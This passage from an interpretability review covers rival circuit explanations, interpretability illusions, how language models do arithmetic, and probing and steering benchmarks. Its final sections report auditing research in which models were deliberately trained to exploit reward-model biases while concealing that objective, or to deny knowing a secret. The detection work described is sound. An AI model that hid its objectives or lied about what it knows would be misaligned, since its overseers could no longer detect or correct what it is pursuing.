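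As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers but didn't remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

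One of their XOR networks shows what these rival explanations can look like. Two of its first-layer neurons, P and Q, each have one range of activations when neither input is true, another when only one is, and a third when both are. To interpret P as a logical signal, someone has to decide which activations count as "false" and which as "true". Depending on the choice, P means either "not both" or "neither". The same goes for Q. A neuron R in the next layer combines P and Q, and the output is the opposite of R.

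| Inputs that are true | P: "not both" | Q: "neither" | R: "if P, then Q" | Output: "not R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | true | true | true | false |
| One | true | false | false | true |
| Both | false | false | true | false |

The rival explanation swaps the roles of P and Q. P now means "neither", Q means "not both", and R means "if Q, then P". The values of R and the output stay the same in every row, and both explanations passed.

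The two explanations do imply different results under intervention, though. Suppose the network runs on one true input, but with P's activation copied from a run with no true inputs. If P means "not both", it is true in both runs, so the output should stay true. If P means "neither", the swap changes it from false to true, which makes R true and the output false. At least one explanation must therefore fail this test. The search that began with circuits checked only whether the meanings fitted the activations on ordinary inputs, so it never tried the swap.

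The search that used interventions was much stricter about algorithms. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR for the same network, and only four passed. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are equivalent and use the same neurons with the labels reversed. The other two are also equivalent to each other, and only add a redundant check that at least one input is true. So all four formulas use the same basic method, with or without an extra step. The location was still ambiguous, because either of two neurons could stand for "at least one".

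The raw counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement, but they are still a good reason not to call a circuit "the" circuit just because it passed a test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out, or requiring the explanation to meet several different criteria. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, similarly, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

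### Matching any network with any algorithm

Interventions are only as informative as the map that connects activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

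1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information is lost.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why. An unrestricted map can label the activations for 1, 3, 5 as "subtotal 4, third number 5", even if the network never computes a subtotal. When a swap calls for "subtotal 9, third number 5", the map only has to supply activations that make the network answer 14, and the assumptions guarantee that such activations exist. The match is perfect, but it doesn't show how the network adds.

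The problem also arose in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps to match Pythia language models to a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also partly matched the smallest trained models, which had never learned it. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

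Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks this trick. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. But the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along its own directions, and a researcher may want to find out whether it does. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the variables, when it may have stored them in another form.

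Testing on new data is a better safeguard. The theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one that works beyond its training examples. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names hadn't appeared in training. The test data therefore has to differ from the training data in a way that matters to the explanation. A simpler example is the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning vanished on another dataset.

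### Directions that use a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden neurons to show how. For an input *x*, the neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron = *x*

The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the answer. Now patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The run on 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and the run on 5 has (5, 0, 5). Along the chosen direction they differ by (2, 2, 0), so the patch gives

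(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch never touched the neuron that normally carries the answer. It used the difference in a neuron with no effect to turn on a neuron that is usually silent.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name, first in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and then in the residual stream. The table gives the average fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one and the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name was ahead on average.

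| What they replaced | Fall in the lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

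The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed a part that the rest of the model ignores. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, and they considered it a faithful representation of the name's position.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that removing this part is a bad test. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron also fails the test, though Makelov's team considered it the obviously faithful choice. When Wu's team kept only the part of its direction that can affect the output, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is 1.8 only if that part is left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives 5, but so does rescaling what remains of the misleading direction. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions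 in this network at either length. Makelov's team also acknowledged that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

The rest of the reply concerns GPT-2, where Wu's team considered a switch rate of 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything, because DAS had reached about 85 per cent on another model and task. Makelov's team had argued that the lead is a better measure, because several components often contribute to one signal and no single one may be enough to change the answer. Their strongest evidence seems to be the comparison with the whole layer. If replacing all of a layer's activations doesn't help the wrong name, a large effect from one direction inside it needs explanation.

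In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) based a general check on this comparison. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing the whole changes a logit difference by 4 and replacing one direction changes it by 12, the rest must contribute about −8. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have an opposing effect, and its larger effect doesn't mean that it represents the concept more cleanly.

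Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole state. In one small model that judges film reviews, changing a single direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect of changing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the method and not from the network. The size of a trained direction's effect is therefore a poor measure of whether it is the right direction.

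### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for neural networks. Researchers have found apparently meaningful sparse autoencoder features in transformers with random weights, and circuits in other random networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe used the activations of a randomly initialised BERT to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

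A random network still receives real text, so its activations can preserve patterns in the words that researchers may mistake for something the network has learned. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the trained network. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained network and 70 per cent on the copy, training accounts for only ten percentage points. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which claim they want to test. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others look much smaller.

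In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) formally tested six published circuits against the usual claims that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, contains the mechanism responsible for it, and has no unnecessary parts. They could remove 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model. Those two circuits were larger than they needed to be, though not necessarily wrong.

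Such tests protect against finding structure where there is none, but they don't help much in choosing between two explanations of a network that has learned its task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a random network a low bar for this reason. When many explanations fit the same observations, it recommends limiting the kinds of explanation allowed. When a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions, like the swap that separates the two readings of P and Q.

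### When two explanations count as one

The paper also defends a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions. A researcher then doesn't always need a unique explanation. Either reading of P and Q predicts the network's answers on ordinary inputs well enough, but someone who plans to edit P needs to know which reading is right, because the two imply different results from the edit. Usefulness can therefore replace uniqueness only when people know in advance what they will use the explanation for. This condition is hard to meet in safety work, where much of the concern is about untested situations.

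Some rival explanations are also the same at a higher level, as the four XOR formulas nearly were. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes counting two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper estimates equivalence from samples, without needing to know what the explanations are.

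To compare two models, they make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the models use the same method, each outcome should be about equally likely. With two comparisons per round, the score is

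congruity = 1 − | number of times the same model's variant is closer / number of rounds − 1 |

Suppose there are 10 rounds, and so 20 comparisons. If the same model's variant is closer in 11 of them, congruity is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9. If it is closer in all 20, congruity is zero.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six methods, of which four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Variants that used the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the measure also detected partial similarity. On the indirect-object task, congruity was high among Pythia models (0.73 on average) and among GPT-2 models (0.92), but low between the two families (0.13). These results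 agree with earlier circuit studies, although two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected.

The results with handmade transformers are more convincing because the right answers were known. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the researchers had to rely on published circuits to decide which components they could change safely, and a mistake there would affect the variants. The measure also depends on linear similarity, so it could miss that two models use the same method if they store the variables in differently curved forms. And if researchers transfer an explanation from a small model to a large one because the two have high congruity, they will also transfer any mistakes in it.

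## Whether findings from small models carry over to large language models

Research on small networks could carry over to large language models in three ways. A large model might use the same algorithm as a small one. It might contain some of the same parts, such as a particular kind of attention head, but use them for other purposes. Or the two might have little in common, but the methods that worked on the small model might still work on the large one. Arithmetic is the best test, because researchers have studied it both in small transformers trained only on arithmetic and in language models that learned it from ordinary text.

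### Long addition in small transformers

Adding 54,321 and 77,779 is harder than modular addition in one respect, because digits can carry. Children start with the units, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the leading digit first, even though that digit may depend on a carry that begins in the units.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a transformer with one layer and three attention heads does this for five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The model computes each answer digit separately, one step before writing it. For the thousands digit, the steps are:

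1. One head reads the two thousands digits and adds them, ignoring any carry.
2. Another head reads the hundreds digits and registers whether they add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. The remaining head reads the tens digits and registers whether they add up to 10 or more.
4. The MLP combines the three results into the answer digit.

A pair of digits that adds up to 9 matters because it passes on any carry from its right. In 445 + 555, a carry starts in the units and has to pass through two such pairs to become the leading 1, but the heads cover only two places to the right. Quirke and Barez therefore predicted that the model would do badly on such sums, and it did, although it could handle 45 + 55. A second model, with a different random start, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness. Quirke and Barez didn't test the MLP's step directly. They assume it has memorised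 an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations (10 × 3 × 2).

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models with up to three layers for a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, which they have since rewritten. They added many long carries to the training data, and 29 of the models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Their proposed algorithm labels each pair of digits "carry", "no carry" or, if the digits add up to 9, "uncertain", and uses the pairs to the right to settle the uncertain cases. In 555 + 448, the pairs from left to right are uncertain, uncertain and carry, so the carry reaches the front and the answer is 1003.

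All 27 accurate models that could add carried out the required steps in the required order. The models differed in which head carried out each step and in how many heads were spare. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with averages. The model kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, or 62 per cent with a harsher kind of replacement. When the researchers instead kept 48 components chosen at random, the model lost all its accuracy.

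This is good evidence that a family of small models shares an algorithm. Quirke and colleagues "make no transfer claim" about larger models. One reason for caution is that many language models, including GPT-J and Llama 3, read a number like 226 as a single token, so they don't need to carry from one digit token to the next, at least for small numbers.

### Waves in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL after extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74 per cent of new sums right. They measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every possible answer, and broke these contributions down into waves along the number line.

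Slow waves favoured answers of roughly the right size. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured answers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 favours every even number, and one with period 10 favours numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118. The slow and fast waves together single out 108. The table gives the model's accuracy after the researchers removed either kind of wave from some of its layers.

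| Layers changed | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention contributes more to the last digit. The mistakes fit this division. Answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves in the MLPs, and by less than 6 without fast waves in attention.

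The resemblance to Nanda's modular addition network is obvious, but another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments gives reason for caution about small models. They trained the same architecture from random weights on addition alone. It reached 94.44 per cent accuracy but developed no fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached only 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent in all five runs when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept these fixed. The waves evidently came from pretraining on text, so someone who had studied only models trained only on this task would have missed them.

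Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without any extra training. They also point out that every wrong sum from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10. That is weak evidence, since a person who forgets to carry makes the same kind of error.

### A helix and a Clock-like procedure

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In each, the representation of a number *a* was close to a combination of nine quantities:

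*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

One part of the representation places the number on a line, and the other parts place it on four circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 after subtracting a full turn, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

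To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on one sum and patched in the first number from another, using the helix's approximation of the activation. This raised the logit of the matching answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably captures only part of how the model represents numbers.

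Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J adds with what they call the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of 28, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into logits. There is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the Clock. The Pizza algorithm also ends with a wave in *a* + *b*, so finding that wave doesn't show how the model produced it. The sum's helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

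### A collection of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to do most of the arithmetic for a given operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when, say, the first number is even. Each of these neurons adds a little to the logit of 158, and their combined effect makes it the model's answer.

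An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. When they switched off neurons for many of the rules that apply to a problem, the models nearly always got it wrong. Switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules reduced accuracy much less.

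Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The rules accumulated gradually and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the modular addition network, where a general algorithm took over from memorised answers. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking at plots of the neurons' activity, so the categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

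### Whether the accounts conflict

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using a mixture of estimation and memorised facts. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates that the sum is around 92. Another contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, much like an entry in an addition table, and favours answers that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Circuit tracing leaves much of the model's computation unexplained, so there may be other paths.

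In all these accounts of pretrained models, contributions work in parallel, some narrowing down the size of the answer and others its remainder. None of the accounts includes the digit-by-digit procedure found in the small transformers. The accounts also overlap more than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues class a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, but it could equally be responding to a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves and straight lines, and GPT-J kept about 75 per cent of its performance when they patched in the modelled values. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but call them only part of the mechanism.

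Two disagreements remain. Zhou and colleagues give attention a large role in finding the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the computation. This may be only because Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL after extra training, while Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J without it. The more important disagreement is whether the model first represents the sum and then derives the answer from it, as in the Clock account, or combines many separate rules that each influence the answer without requiring a shared intermediate result, as in the heuristics account.

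An experiment could test whether the later layers read the answer from the helix or whether many rules respond to the inputs directly. Suppose GPT-J receives 36 + 59, and a researcher overwrites only the helix for the sum at layer 19 with the helix for 71. If the later layers read the answer from that helix, the model should output 71, whatever the original inputs were. If many rules still respond to 36 and 59, the output should often stay near 95 or vary with the inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patches were a partial test, because they measured the average rise in a logit over 100 pairs of prompts, not whether the answer changed for each pair. Even if the experiment clearly succeeded, layers 14 to 18 might still build the helix with a collection of heuristics.

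### Induction heads

An algorithm found in a small model may not carry over to a larger one, even if its parts do. The best-known example of a recurring part is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. Anthropic researchers described it in two-layer, attention-only transformers in 2021 (Elhage et al.) and found heads with the same behaviour in much larger models in 2022 (Olsson et al.). Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that induction heads are so common because they work directly on tokens and repeating an earlier sequence is an obvious way to predict text.

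Researchers disagree about what else induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues argued that they may be the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their evidence was causal in small models without MLPs but mostly correlational in larger ones. Exact copying can't complete a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" with "dry", because that word hasn't appeared yet. An induction head could help only if it matched something more abstract than a repeated token, such as "a word followed by its opposite", and Trott notes that some heads may do this. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt argued that heads carrying a compact representation of the task matter more than induction heads for learning from examples, especially in larger models.

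The evidence that induction heads recur across models is much stronger than the evidence that they are equally important in every model. Even in a two-layer model, the usual account of induction heads did badly under causal scrubbing until Redwood's researchers revised it. A familiar head in a new model is therefore a good place to start, but researchers still have to test what it contributes.

### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

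Trott points out that saying two models have "the same circuit" can mean several things, and distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Functional:** the parts do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they connect to other parts in the same way, as induction heads do to previous-token heads.
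- **Configurational:** their weights or activations form similar geometric patterns.

Trott considers only the functional kind of match necessary. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 of a layer to do the same job in two models. But matches of several kinds make it more plausible that two circuits are alike.

To try out the scheme, Trott measured how strongly each head in the Pythia models attends to the previous token. He used four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints during training. In all the models, heads that specialise in the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. Larger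 models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

The position of the strongest heads varied more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they had only a weak tendency to appear in the middle layers.

The timing result could help researchers decide when to look for these heads in another model of the same family. But some of the agreement is to be expected, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be strongly correlated. All the models also had similar architectures and the same training data. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not remove them, so the study did not test whether they do the same job in every model, which is the one necessary kind of correspondence.

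### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many findings fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their experiments support. The paper uses a ladder of three kinds of evidence, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from a lower rung can't justify a claim on a higher one. The table shows how the ladder applies to arithmetic.

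| Rung | Example | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe can read the answer from a layer's activations | That later layers use this information |
| Intervention | Patching in a helix changes the answers to a set of sums | That the model has no other route to the answer |
| Counterfactual | A particular edit would have corrected one particular wrong answer | That the same edit would help with other sums |

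In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might report an intervention and then call the result "the" circuit for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues judged the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so the study is better evidence of unclear writing than of false results.

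They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for simple edits, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is harder to test, because the researcher must first know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

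Their other condition is that an experiment can separate two properties only if one sometimes changes without the other. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about sport, no method can determine from that data alone whether a direction represents cheerfulness or sport. Similarly, the studies of arithmetic used only numbers that each fit into one token, so they can't show whether the helix occurs for numbers in general or only for single-token numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads numbers digit by digit, must need an additional method to combine the digits.

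Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would hold on the proxy but fail later. Researchers need a similar argument to claim that a finding holds in a new model. They should identify what the models have in common and give evidence that the mechanism depends only on those shared features. Barez and colleagues list generalisability among the field's open problems.

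### The case on each side

Arithmetic is one success for research on small models. Kantamneni and Tegmark took their hypothesis from Nanda's network and tested it in GPT-J, a model about 30,000 times as large. Without the small network, people might not have thought to look for circles in GPT-J. The methods also carried over, with some changes. Researchers could still run every sum in a limited range, apply a Fourier transform, and replace activations with a formula. Patching each of GPT-J's roughly 450,000 neurons separately would have taken too much compute, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

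A sceptic could still doubt that the small network explains the large one. The modular addition networks learned different frequencies each time they were trained, and their formula didn't predict which periods a language model would use. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 probably reflect the decimal system. Pretrained models are therefore more alike in this respect than the small networks were, for a reason that studying the small networks couldn't reveal. Researchers also haven't isolated the multiplication step that would make the large model's procedure a Clock. Finally, arithmetic comes with a ready-made theory to test, unlike most of what a language model does.

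Findings on arithmetic support the methods more than the particular algorithms, but researchers mostly fitted their explanations to a model after examining it. Predicting results in advance would be a better test. Researchers could train language models of several sizes, with several random seeds for each size, on text in which all numbers are in base 12. Before looking inside the largest models, they would use the smallest to predict which wave periods the largest would use, which sums they would get wrong, and how removing each wave would change their answers. If the periods came from the number system, they should change to values such as 3, 4, 6 and 12. A second group would predict the same things from the largest models' behaviour alone. If the first group did no better, the small models would have added nothing to what people could learn by testing the large ones.

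## Whether knowledge of internals beats simpler methods

Researchers have compared methods that use a model's internals with simpler ones. Some comparisons involve detecting a concept in a text or steering a model's answers. In others, investigators look for a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who ask for something harmful. They compared a simpler method, a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with a sparse probe that uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it has fewer accidental patterns to pick up.

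They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). The test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capitals. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

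The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

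The autoencoder did help the team clean its data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected such differences before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested whether adding sparse probes to five ordinary kinds improved results. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. With plenty of training data, they picked a sparse probe for 14 tasks, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the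 other, or when some labels were wrong.

They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The result also depended on how much effort went into the simpler method. Sparse probes that used only the last token of a text won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. They won on 19.6 per cent when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the sparse probes won on 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever the researchers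 tried hard to build a strong baseline.

One reason may be that autoencoders often find the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, despite explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both autoencoders and linear probes fail on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training.

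### Steering and AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The benchmark also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text.

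| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
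| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting one average from another. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Counting words detected concepts about as well as carefully chosen features, which suggests that the detection test doesn't require much understanding of the model.

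The concepts came from the autoencoders' own list of labels, which should have favoured the autoencoders. But those labels were written automatically, and Wu and colleagues say the labels' quality explains at least part of the poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. With labels from several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

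Poor labels therefore explain much of the autoencoders' low score. The match with LoRA is less certain, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

### A model with a hidden objective

Auditing games test understanding better than steering contests do. In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour or goal into a model and investigators try to find it. The investigators must come up with the right hypothesis themselves, and the organisers know whether it is correct. In a steering contest, the concept is named in advance, so a method can score well without revealing anything new about the model.

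Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and further training taught it to conceal this.

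Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model text and read its replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to get the model to reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. Fuller access therefore helped, but the game doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's internals and how much from its training data. In a later discussion of Google DeepMind's results, Marks said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, had proved a good baseline in the game, and that this had lowered his estimate of how often interpretability beats other methods.

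### Later audits

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One knew the user's gender, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. Sparse autoencoders usually helped it, as did the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to middle-layer activations to see which tokens score highest. But when the researchers asked for the secret directly, prefilling the start of the model's answer worked better. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for gender and the coded instruction, but almost nothing worked for the secret word.

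Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain the secret. They also found that their first version of the experiment made methods using internals look unrealistically good, because they had trained two of the models only on data related to the secret, which left strong traces in the activations. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data removed much of that advantage.

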